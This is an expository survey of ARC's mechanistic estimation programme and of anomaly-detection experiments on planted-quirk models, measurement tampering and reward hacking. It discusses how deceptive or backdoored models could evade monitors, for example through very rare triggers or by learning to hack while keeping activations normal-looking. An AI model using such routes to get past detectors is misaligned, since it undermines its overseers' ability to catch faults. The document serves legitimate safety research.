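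In ARC's example of three independent one-in-a-million conditions, about three million samples are enough for an estimate that would otherwise take about $10^{18}$. This shortcut relies on two facts about the inside of the system: the detector outputs 1 only if all three conditions hold, and the conditions are independent on the chosen inputs. The three million samples could not establish independence, because they would almost certainly contain no case in which all three conditions hold, even if the true rate were one in a billion. Someone who wrongly assumed independence could therefore underestimate the rate by a factor of a billion without noticing anything wrong in the samples.

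### Passing a distribution through the layers

An algorithm that estimates such probabilities automatically has to find the relevant conditions itself. ARC's simplest proposal, layer-by-layer modelling, assumes that the detector $C$ is also a neural network, so that model and detector form one chain of layers $f_0, f_1, \dots, f_{n-1}$ that outputs 0 or 1. The method passes a whole probability distribution through this chain, instead of one input at a time as in ordinary testing. It starts with the input distribution $P_0 = D$, works out an approximate distribution $P_1$ for the activations after the first layer, uses $P_1$ to work out $P_2$, and so on. The estimate is the probability that $P_n$ assigns to the output 1.

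The method depends heavily on which distributions the algorithm may use at each step. A finite list of inputs makes every step exact, but this amounts to ordinary testing and misses any catastrophic input that a red team couldn't find and add to the list. A multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve in many dimensions, spreads some probability over every possible input and needs only a mean for each activation and a covariance for each pair. The activations after a layer are usually no longer Gaussian, so the algorithm replaces their distribution with the Gaussian that has the same means and covariances. This is the best-fitting Gaussian as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of fit.

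A single unit is enough to show the problem. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If its input $Z$ follows the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, then its output has

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{variance} = \frac12 - \frac{1}{2\pi} \approx 0.34.$$

The algorithm therefore describes the output as a Gaussian with that mean and variance. Suppose a catastrophe occurs whenever the output exceeds 4. The true probability of this is the chance that $Z$ exceeds 4, about 1 in 32,000. Under the fitted Gaussian, 4 is 6.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimate is about 1 in 3 billion, which is too low by a factor of roughly 90,000. The fit can also overestimate probabilities. A ReLU unit never outputs a number below −0.5, but the Gaussian gives such outputs a probability of about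 6%.

The mean and variance are exact here, but they mostly reflect typical inputs. Two distributions with the same mean and variance can have very different tails.

ARC's other method has a similar weakness. It describes each layer as a sum of features that switch on independently, much like the sparse autoencoders that interpretability researchers use to break activations into meaningful parts. Researchers normally fit an autoencoder to sampled activations, whereas ARC computes a bound on the quality of the fit by formula, so events that appear in no sample can in principle affect the result. But a method that optimizes overall fit may leave out a feature that could matter a great deal for catastrophes and hardly at all for describing typical activations, such as ARC's example of a feature for lethality. ARC called the search for a better measure a major open question. As of 2024, none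 of its methods had beaten importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the rare event is common and then reweights them. A method ARC tested later, quadratic logit decomposition, didn't beat it either.

### What gets lost between layers

Some errors come from estimating layer by layer, and a better family of distributions would not fix them. Read, who also found the awkward Boolean formula in the backdoor game, built a two-layer example. The first layer keeps the input $x$ and adds a value $h(x)$, where $h$ is a complicated function that equals 1 on half of all inputs. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two values match, which they always do. An algorithm that can't analyse $h$ has to treat the two values as independent coin tosses, so it estimates a 50% chance that the output is 1, when the true probability is 100%. To get this right, it would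 have to detect that both layers do the same calculation, which requires modelling all the layers together.

Neyman showed that this leads to a dilemma. Any set of activations in a real network comes from some input. If the modelled distribution includes impossible combinations of activations, then a network that checks its own activations for consistency will be assigned some probability of failing the check, even though it never fails on a real input. If the distribution includes only possible combinations, it corresponds to some real distribution of inputs, and the estimate cannot be above zero unless a catastrophic input exists. This rules out some sensible estimates. Suppose a function on $N$ inputs is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on exactly one input, and no feasible computation can tell which. The sensible estimate of how often it outputs 1 is $1/(2N)$, but an algorithm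 restricted to possible combinations will generally have to answer 0.

ARC avoids this problem by keeping only summary quantities, such as averages and correlations, instead of the full distribution. The approach allows these quantities to contradict one another, as long as nobody has found the contradiction. ARC's best results so far use this approach.

### Estimates that use advice

Since exact answers are infeasible in general, ARC uses logical formulas to show what a good guess might look like. A 3-CNF formula is a list of clauses, each of which is true if at least one of up to three variables has its specified value. A random assignment satisfies a clause with three distinct variables 7/8 of the time, so treating $k$ such clauses as independent gives an estimate of $(7/8)^k$ for the chance that all of them are true. One of ARC's examples has three clauses and five variables, which gives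 an estimate of 67%, while the exact answer is 20 assignments out of 32, or 62.5%.

Extra structure can change the estimate a lot. If one variable appears unnegated in 20 clauses, setting it to true satisfies all 20, and an estimate that treats this case separately may be far higher.

The simple estimate is right on average for randomly chosen formulas, but it could be useless for a formula selected by a training process. ARC again proposes monitoring the training process, since the information that makes the formula different from a random one must have been available during training.

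ARC turned the hope for good estimates with such advice into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with architecture $M$ and weights $\theta$, with the catastrophe detector included, and let $\pi$ be an explanation of the network, which serves as advice to the estimator. Simplified, the conjecture is that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator $G_M$ such that for any weights $\theta$ there is some advice $\pi$, not much longer than $\theta$ itself, with

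$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2$$

for every tolerance $\varepsilon$, in about the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. Sampling achieves about this error with the same number of runs, for instance 10,000 runs for a tolerance of 1%. The context $c$, a part of the input chosen at random after $\pi$ is fixed, is there to block a cheat. Without it, the advice could simply state the right answer. With enough possible contexts, a table of all the answers would exceed the length limit.

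ARC asks only that an estimator match sampling because some functions have no structure to exploit, and for those no method may do better than sampling. It expects to do much better than sampling on trained networks, and estimating tail risk will require that. If the true probability is $10^{-18}$, an estimator that always returns 0 satisfies the inequality at any tolerance for which sampling is practical. The principle could therefore be true without helping to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

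### What "mechanistic" rules out

The word "mechanistic" is essential to the conjecture, because an estimator that simply sampled would otherwise satisfy it trivially. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour, and it applies to the parts of a network as well as to its outputs. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general, whether those samples are inputs or come from a mechanistically computed model of an earlier layer.

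Winer of ARC illustrates the rule with the question of whether the numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion, more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 have an even number and 480 an odd number. Extrapolating from this sample gives the even group an estimated lead of 4 percentage points overall. Mechanistic estimation starts from the presumption that the two groups balance and that one number's result gives no information about another's. The estimate is therefore a lead of 40 among the numbers checked and none among the rest, or about 0.000004 percentage points overall. The 1,000 numbers may be chosen at random, because the rule forbids only extrapolating from them to the rest.

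Such an estimator does badly if its presumptions are false. ARC holds that there will then be a reason why they are false, which someone can supply as advice. The estimator is useful for safety because it never treats good behaviour on a million test inputs as evidence about the next input, an inference that a deceptively aligned model would exploit in an ordinary evaluation. However, without good advice, a mechanistic estimate may be worthless, even for a model that sampling would measure easily.

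### Networks before training

ARC's strongest result concerns untrained networks. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) reported joint work with Christiano, Winer and three others on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. The networks have $n$ ReLU units in each hidden layer, random weights, and Gaussian noise as input. The task is to estimate the average output for a given set of weights.

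The method, cumulant propagation, extends the Gaussian approach. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, the third measures lopsidedness, and later ones describe finer details of its shape. With several activations there are also joint cumulants, of which covariance is the simplest. For a Gaussian, every cumulant after the second is zero. The output of the ReLU unit above has a third cumulant of about 0.33, which cumulant propagation can keep but the Gaussian fit discards.

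At each layer, the algorithm derives the cumulants of the next layer's activations from those of the current layer, without running the network on any input. It then drops the terms that contribute too little to justify the computation they require. A larger compute budget lets it keep more terms.

Sampling reaches a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. ARC's best algorithm reaches the same order of error in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, so for any fixed depth it is faster than sampling once the network is wide enough. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) contains the proofs. These don't establish how wide the network must be, so ARC also tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. On these networks, its best algorithms had lower error than sampling at computing budgets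 spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same error.

The advantage was even larger in the tail. Sampling $N$ times is nearly useless for estimating probabilities well below $1/N$. With about the same computation, ARC's algorithm sometimes came within 30% of the true value for probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$. For a developer who can run a million samples, that is a probability of 1 in 100 million. This is a real gain, and Matolcsi wrote his criticism of tail-risk estimation before ARC had anything like it. But 1 in 100 million is still far from the $10^{-18}$ in ARC's own example. A developer who can run only 10,000 samples could estimate probabilities down to about one in a million, and so could not distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion.

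Hilton also used the estimates for training. ARC trained one network to imitate another of a different width, using only a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked no better than ordinary training, but it showed that training against such an estimate is possible.

ARC has extended the approach to other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) estimates averages of a product of many simple random factors, such as the probability that all the output units of a one-layer ReLU network are active at once, or the number of assignments that satisfy a random 3-CNF formula. The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the running result after each step, keeping the information most likely to matter given what the remaining factors tend to look like. These problems have no learned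 weights, so they don't require advice.

ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper, even when the networks are random. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) describes a contest that ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched in June 2026 to improve on ARC's algorithms. For this reason, the opening round keeps the width at 256 but doubles the depth to eight hidden layers. Entrants submit an algorithm, and the one with the lowest mean squared error within a limit on computation wins. The later rounds carry at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants may use language models to write their code and may use sampling, though ARC strongly expects the best algorithms to avoid sampling. The contest is a fair test of ARC's view on this one problem, because a win by a sampling method would count against that view.

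### Networks after training

ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would update the estimate each time training changes the weights. Hilton expects the inductive step to be much harder.

The results so far support him. In November 2025 ARC reported progress towards matching sampling on trained networks with two layers. Two months later it published a collection of trained models that it had been unable to fully understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents them as a challenge to the whole field of interpretability. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that it studied at length has 432, and ARC did not fully understand it.

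The 432-parameter model reads ten numbers one after another and keeps a running state in 16 units. It uses 16 weights to read in each number, 256 to update the state and 160 to produce the answer. ARC uses "explanation" to mean a mechanistic estimate of how often the model is right. The crudest estimate assumes that the model picks one of the ten positions at random, which gives an accuracy of 10%. Better estimates must use more of the structure in the weights.

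ARC judges them by two standards. The stricter one, surprise accounting, adds up, in bits, how surprising the model's accuracy remains given the explanation, plus any surprising coincidences within the explanation. A model is fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. The easier standard is to match the error of sampling with the same amount of compute. Hilton would consider meeting even this standard a major research breakthrough for most of the larger AlgZoo models, including the one with 432 parameters.

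Current language models are around a billion times larger. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, solving randomly generated maths problems. Anyone can measure how often it succeeds by running it, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing its weights. ARC is betting that explanations can be found with a practical amount of compute, and Christiano thinks this bet is less likely than not to succeed. The failure on AlgZoo is *failure 2, no affordable search*, and it occurred in a network small enough to print on a page. Nobody tried to hide anything in these weights, so obfuscation did not cause the failure.

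### Facts that are not in the weights

A formula defines the inputs to AlgZoo's tasks, but real inputs come from people, so some of the risk depends on what people do. The model that misbehaves only on prompts that are untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once is an example. Suppose each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Under the presumption of independence, all three occur together with probability $(2/10{,}000)^3$, or 8 in a trillion. If the three properties always occurred together, the probability would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. Even perfect knowledge of the model would not show which figure is closer to the truth, because that depends on how often the properties occur together in the prompts people write.

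ARC has replied that an explanation only needs to capture such correlations to the extent that the model has learned them. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, this fact is somewhere in its weights, and a good explanation should include it. Matolcsi accepts this standard for catching a scheming model, but points out that it is too weak for ordinary risk assessment. An operator wants to know how often users will provoke the model into misbehaving, and the model's weights usually don't contain that information.

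Winer's more practical answer is to learn about the inputs from samples and use mechanistic methods only for the model. Training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, possibly to the point of fooling them, but nothing has similarly shaped how often people ask homework questions. In his simplest example, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown mean, so an estimator can infer the mean from the samples and compute the rest.

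This can save a lot of data. Suppose we draw 1,000 samples from a bell curve with a true mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the model fails on inputs above 3. Plain sampling yields one or two failures, so its estimate is typically off by more than 80%. Inferring the mean first reduces the typical error to about 10%. But the saving depends on the bell curve being the right shape that far out, and 1,000 samples provide very little evidence about that. So for ordinary risks, some of *failure 6, the wrong distribution*, remains however good the mechanistic part becomes.

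Matolcsi's deepest worry in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. His example is a language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama". The causes lie in American history, and the network contains only the resulting regularity, so anyone explaining the network has to accept that regularity as given. But if we can accept regularities as given, we might also accept "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to", and then the explanation would reveal nothing about deception. Requiring an explanation for everything is no better. A model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, and a search that had to find a common cause would use up its compute deriving the theory of gravity.

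Matolcsi imagines giving ChatGPT ten random words from the dictionary and trying to estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending in a threat to kill the user. He doubts that anyone could estimate this from the weights, because so many strange stories could end that way. Tools make the estimate harder still. If the model can search the web as it writes, the probability also depends on what is on the web.

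In the discussion below Matolcsi's essay, an ARC researcher argued that a formal theory of heuristic arguments, developed well enough to apply to neural networks, would surely be useful for something even if the larger plan failed. Matolcsi asked for an application that did not depend on handling brute facts about the world. After talking with others, the researcher conceded that no realistic alignment application could avoid such facts, if only because every model worth worrying about learns from real-world data. The one exception they had found was tail-risk estimation for a formally defined input distribution and a formally defined catastrophe, and they did not find it especially compelling.

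Realistic inputs can be defined formally as the prompts that a second network produces from random noise. Another commenter in the thread notes that this only moves the difficulty to the second network, which has to be trained on real data and whose behaviour then needs explaining too.

In 2026 a researcher who had recently returned to ARC replied with a bolder position. ARC no longer accepts any purely computational fact without explanation. If a chess program rarely wins after losing its queen, an estimator should be able to derive how often it wins more accurately than by playing out the games. ARC accepts only facts about the data without explanation, and it prefers the simplest of these. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters, whereas "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that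 favours simple facts would not adopt the latter.

This answer is clearer than the one ARC had in 2025, and it removes the need to draw an arbitrary line. The researcher acknowledges that it makes the plan look much more ambitious, but thinks it moves the difficulty to the earlier steps and makes the later ones more plausible. ARC cannot test the answer until it can explain networks trained on purely computational tasks, such as the AlgZoo models.

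### A trigger too rare to register

The model that waits for the prime factors of RSA-2048 raises a different problem, which even a perfect estimator would not solve. If the two factors are of similar length, there are roughly $10^{305}$ primes of the right size, so a red team that guesses at random has a probability of around $10^{-305}$ of including the right one. Training the model to reduce such a small risk would have no effect, because the ordinary errors in the estimate would be far larger than any benefit. The ARC researcher who made the concession about real-world data also counted this among the objections that worried them most.

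ARC acknowledged the problem in 2024. It hopes to understand the input distribution as well as the model does. If a model plans around an event because it expects the event to happen, the estimator should use that expectation as information. This would expose a model that expects somebody to eventually factor the number, even though nobody can yet write down the input that will trigger it.

Matolcsi replies that this changes the task, because the relevant probability is now one the model uses while planning, and estimating it requires extracting a belief the model has an incentive to hide. That is ELK, the problem the two methods were meant to help solve, and he does not see how passing distributions through layers would help. The objection rules out tail-risk estimation as a guarantee against every possible schemer. It matters less for a stand-alone tool, because only a deceptive and very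 careful model would choose such a trigger, and many backdoors and accidental failures have triggers that a red team could at least include in a distribution.

### What a sceptic could use now

Developers can already use the simplest idea in ARC's plan, even if they reject the rest. When a failure has to get past several safeguards, they can measure how often each one fails and multiply the rates to estimate how often all of them fail together. They should do this only when they have good reason to treat the safeguards as independent. A filter, a monitor and a human reviewer may all fail on the same well-disguised output, and a deceptive model would search for such outputs.

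Cumulant propagation works and its code is public, but it applies to networks with random weights, which nobody deploys. It might eventually help engineers who study how networks behave at the start of training. The Gaussian method can in principle run on trained networks, but its error of 90,000 on a single unit is too large to report its output as a probability. At most, developers could use its output as a score to reduce during training, as Matolcsi recommends for simpler tools, and they would have to check by other means that a lower score went with fewer failures.

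AlgZoo may be the most useful of these results to an outsider, because its value doesn't depend on ARC being right. Any group that claims to have a method for explaining networks can try it on the 432-parameter model and compare the method's estimate with the result from sampling. A developer who needs to estimate a trained language model's failure rate today still has to run the model.

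## Experiments on models that reach an answer in two ways

In a LessWrong post, Erik Jenner and several collaborators proposed a programme of experiments on anomaly detectors to complement ARC's theoretical work. In their version of the task, the detector receives a batch of untrusted inputs as well as the trusted set, and has to sort that batch into normal and anomalous cases. It may use the untrusted inputs in advance, but without labels, since labels would make the task ordinary classification.

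The experimenter decides what counts as anomalous, which avoids failure 1, the lack of a definition. In the most common design, the experimenter trains a model that can reach its answer in two ways, then checks whether the detector can identify which one the model used.

### Distance from normal activations

The simplest detectors need no explanation of the network. A developer runs the network on the trusted set, records the activations at some layer, and fits a probability distribution to them. Each new input then gets a score for how far its activations lie from that distribution. The usual choice is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For a list of activations $x$, the score is the Mahalanobis distance

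$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

For a single activation, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several, it also takes their correlations into account. Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The squared distance is then

$$d(x)^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}.$$

The point (2, 2) scores 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2, while (2, −2) scores 15.2/0.19, or 80. Both points are the same ordinary distance from the mean, and neither contains an activation more than two standard deviations from its average. The second point scores higher because the two activations normally rise and fall together, and here one is high while the other is low.

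Both of Neyman's objections to outlier tests apply to this score. It ignores how much each direction affects the output, and it misses patterns that involve three activations at once. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 1 or −1 at random, and $x_3$ is always their product. Every pairwise correlation is zero, so all eight combinations get the same distance, including the four that never occur in the trusted data. The local outlier factor, a common alternative, doesn't assume the data are Gaussian. It compares the density of trusted points around the new point with the density around its nearest neighbours.

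### Models with a planted quirk

The standard test models come from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) eight open language models on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models should answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and follow a particular faulty rule if it mentions Bob. When asked to check a sum, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of the true answer, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. He says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. Bob is often right by luck, and both characters give the same kind of one-word answer, so the output alone doesn't show which rule the model used.

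Mallen and colleagues also fitted the detector to the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, then tested whether it could distinguish Bob from Alice on the hardest quarter. This imitates a supervisor who can check only easy answers. It also tests for false alarms (failure 3), because Alice's hard questions are new to the detector too.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The first detector used probes, small classifiers that each learned to predict Alice's answers from the model's activations at one layer. The detector applied the Mahalanobis distance to the outputs of all the probes together. With the best probes, its AUROC averaged about 0.95. It was almost perfect on most tasks and weaker on questions about capitals, science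 and authors, where the models' behavior differed less between the two characters.

### Detecting the rule or detecting the name

A flaw in these results is that every trusted prompt mentions Alice, while every faulty test prompt mentions Bob instead. A detector could therefore score perfectly by detecting that Alice's name is missing, regardless of what the model does with the question.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) removed this cue by using 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted prompts use four of the Alice-like names. The test prompts use the twelve other Alice-like names or twelve Bob-like ones, so every test name is new to the detector. With the Mahalanobis detector on one of the paper's two models, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition. On the other tasks, detection stayed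 the same or got worse, often by a large amount. Some of the success on the original prompts must therefore have come from the name.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B served as an accidental control because it failed to learn the faulty rule on three tasks, although its prompts contained the same names. On those tasks the detectors averaged between 0.42 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing. So with the extra names, the wording of the prompt is not enough for detection, and the detectors work only if the model has learned to treat the two groups of names differently.

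It is unclear what the detectors respond to. They did about as well on questions where both rules give the same answer as on questions where they give different answers. The local outlier factor on the other model, Mistral 7B, had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.81 respectively. The detectors therefore don't depend on the answer being wrong. They may be detecting Bob's rule even when it gives the right answer, as a mechanistic detector should, or they may be detecting only that the model has classed the name as Bob-like. The experiment can't separate these two explanations because the rule and the classification always occur together in a quirky model. The difference matters because a real fault might have no such label in the activations.

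### No detector worked everywhere

Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of features besides plain activations. The most important came from attribution patching, a fast way to estimate how much the model's preference between "yes" and "no" would change if part of its activations were replaced, for instance with their average. This measures effects on the output, so it addresses Neyman's first objection. They also tried features from sparse autoencoders, and a method related to attribution patching that estimates how much replacing activations would reduce a probe's accuracy.

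Some detectors were "online" and learned only from the trusted set, while "offline" detectors also used the whole unlabelled batch of test cases. The best offline score, quantum entropy, is based on directions in which the test batch varies much more than the trusted data. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.852 and 0.762 for the best online scores. If the scores of good and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 catches only about a fifth of the bad cases when it wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

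The results varied greatly between tasks. This table gives the mean AUROC over the detectors and the AUROC of the best one, rounded to two decimal places:

| Task | Llama, mean | Llama, best | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
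| Squaring | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| City population | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Hemisphere | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Science questions | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

For every arithmetic task, at least one detector was almost perfect, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. The Mahalanobis detector's average of 0.741 on Llama combines five arithmetic tasks, where it scored between 0.96 and 1, with five others, where it scored between 0.37 and 0.54. Three of the low-scoring tasks are the ones on which Llama never learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. Without them, the average rises to about 0.86. The other two low-scoring tasks, city population and sentiment, are real misses, because Llama had learned to answer differently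 for Bob-like names and the detector still did no better than guessing.

A separate problem with the science questions was that the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so normal answers to hard questions also looked unusual. Such a shift does not always make detectors fail. They did well with Mistral on the population task, where the shift was equally extreme.

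Attribution patching is close to ARC's idea, but EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reported that no detector based on it consistently beat those that used only activations. Attribution features did work in a few cases where activations failed. For example, when Mistral had to judge whether one sentence implied another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on attribution features and 0.513 on activations. But a developer facing an unknown fault could not tell in advance which features to trust, and simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

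Running many activation-based detectors at once does not help much either, because they tend to fail in the same places. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis detector had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of a detector that counts sparse autoencoder features never active on the trusted set. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such methods may be effective where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and better tests.

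### Why the faults in Llama were harder to find

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* traces much of the difference between the two models to how far apart the Alice and Bob cases lay in activation space. Johnston and colleagues measured this as the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the total variance. No detector performed well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1. Llama generally had the lower ratios.

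Computing this ratio requires examples of the fault, so a developer who has only trusted data can't use it to judge whether a detector is likely to work. The team also tried the variance of the model's outputs, which can be computed without labelled faults, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in the ratio.

Llama also followed the faulty rules less strongly outside arithmetic, which explains some of the failures, but its quirk was strong on sentiment and most detectors still failed there. EleutherAI concluded that models can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that its methods can't reliably detect, and it gave the work a lower priority. Llama was the more capable of the two models, so detection may become harder as models improve, but two models are far too few to establish that.

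### Sensors that agree for the wrong reason

A name in the prompt determines which rule a quirky model uses. An earlier benchmark from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, is closer to ARC's example of the diamond in the vault. For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to predict several yes-or-no measurements of a situation from a description of it. In the trusted set, the measurements are always correct. In the untrusted set, they sometimes all indicate success when the real outcome was a failure. The detector has to separate these fake successes from real ones without labels for the untrusted cases.

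| Dataset | Measurements | What the detector must find out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents of a list in a Python program | Whether the diamond is still in the list | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would learn from a bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | Whether the AI in the story met its profit target | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
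| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains joy, predictions or a film reference | Whether the original text met the condition for adding them | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe with true labels |
| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its test cases | Whether the program is right | No technique beat the baselines |

The trusted sets contain only easy cases, such as programs of at most four lines. Simple baselines, like training a classifier on the trusted set alone, often failed to generalize to harder cases. On the generated stories, some baselines scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate fake successes above real ones.

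The most reliable technique was a probe for evidence of tampering, which Christiano helped devise. It learns to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted cases in which the measurements contradict each other, a sign of incomplete tampering. The hope is that the model represents complete tampering in a similar way. The probe is a practical variant of ARC's test for incomplete tampering that uses contradictions already in the data instead of creating them by deleting actions.

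The technique needs to learn from failed tampering attempts, and the text and function datasets contain none that leave strong evidence behind, which may be why it did worse on them. Checking functions is the task closest to one that developers already face, since AI-written code can pass every test and still be wrong. But the models used were also poor at predicting the test results, so the failure may be due more to those models than to the detection method. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering by hand, and no model was trying to evade the detectors.

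Jenner listed better methods and harder tasks for this benchmark first among the proposed projects. Johnston and colleagues also fitted their detectors to a trusted set of easy cases. But Redwood's best technique has no counterpart for quirky models, because they have no separate sensors that could contradict each other.

### Comparing inputs by changing the weights

A newer approach doesn't use activations at all. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, they measure the model's loss on every trusted example, which is a measure of how improbable the changed model makes the right answer. They do the same for a new input, using the answer that the original model gave. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together as the weights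 change. The basic score for a new input $x$ with original answer $\hat y$ is its average correlation with the $n$ trusted examples $z_i$,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $w$ stands for the changed weights. A low score suggests an anomaly.

Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden fault must depend mainly on combinations of weights that normal answers hardly use, because otherwise it would damage normal performance. Their argument resembles the theorem about small decision trees, in which rare behaviour requires a rarely used path. It is weaker for failure 4, the familiar motive, because a schemer could use the same reasoning to behave well and to betray its operators.

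On quirky addition, the method separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but the test used the original two names and questions no harder than those in training. Activation-based detectors had already reached 1.000 on addition with new names and harder questions, so the result isn't evidence that the method would find the faults that detectors missed in Llama.

A more informative test used a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, that answers abusively whenever it infers from a biography in the prompt that the user is a software engineer. The new method scored 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. But it takes about 12 seconds per input on that model, while activation-based detectors take about 0.1 seconds, so its inventors suggest using it to check cases that a faster detector has already flagged.

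### Flagging bad training signals

Johnston and colleagues wanted to flag suspicious episodes during training so that developers could investigate or discard them. One target would be reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score without doing what its developers wanted.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for signs of reward hacking in the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions using sparse autoencoder features. They tested the classifier on versions trained on a mixture of both kinds of data and scored it against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. When 5% of the mixture was reward hacking, the classifier's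 F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of hacks it catches, was between 0.76 and 0.91.

The activations in these models carry a usable signal, but the classifier was trained on labelled examples of hacking, which an anomaly detector wouldn't have. The two training sets also differed in ways other than hacking, so the classifier may partly have recognised which data a model had been fine-tuned on, much as the first detectors tested on quirky models could respond to a name. When the models reasoned step by step, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning for Llama and late for Qwen, so a monitor that checks only one part of an answer could miss it.

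A detector may also stop working once developers train on its output. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that a signal's value depends on whether developers train against it, use it as a fixed filter, or only consult it when investigating. A model penalised for suspicious activations might learn to hack while keeping its activations normal-looking. Jenner proposed testing whether training against a detector stops a model from tampering or only teaches it to evade detection. The experiments on quirky models didn't test this.

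### Planted faults and clean trusted sets

Jenner acknowledges that benchmarks in which the experimenter already knows which cases are bad might all be poor proxies for realistic cases, and that it might be hard to tell. Training on thousands of Bob's answers may give his rule an unusually distinct mechanism, whereas a scheming model might betray its operators without ever having done so in training. Success on Bob's arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch a schemer. Failure is more informative, because there is little reason to trust a detector with a subtler fault if it misses a crude rule that someone planted deliberately.

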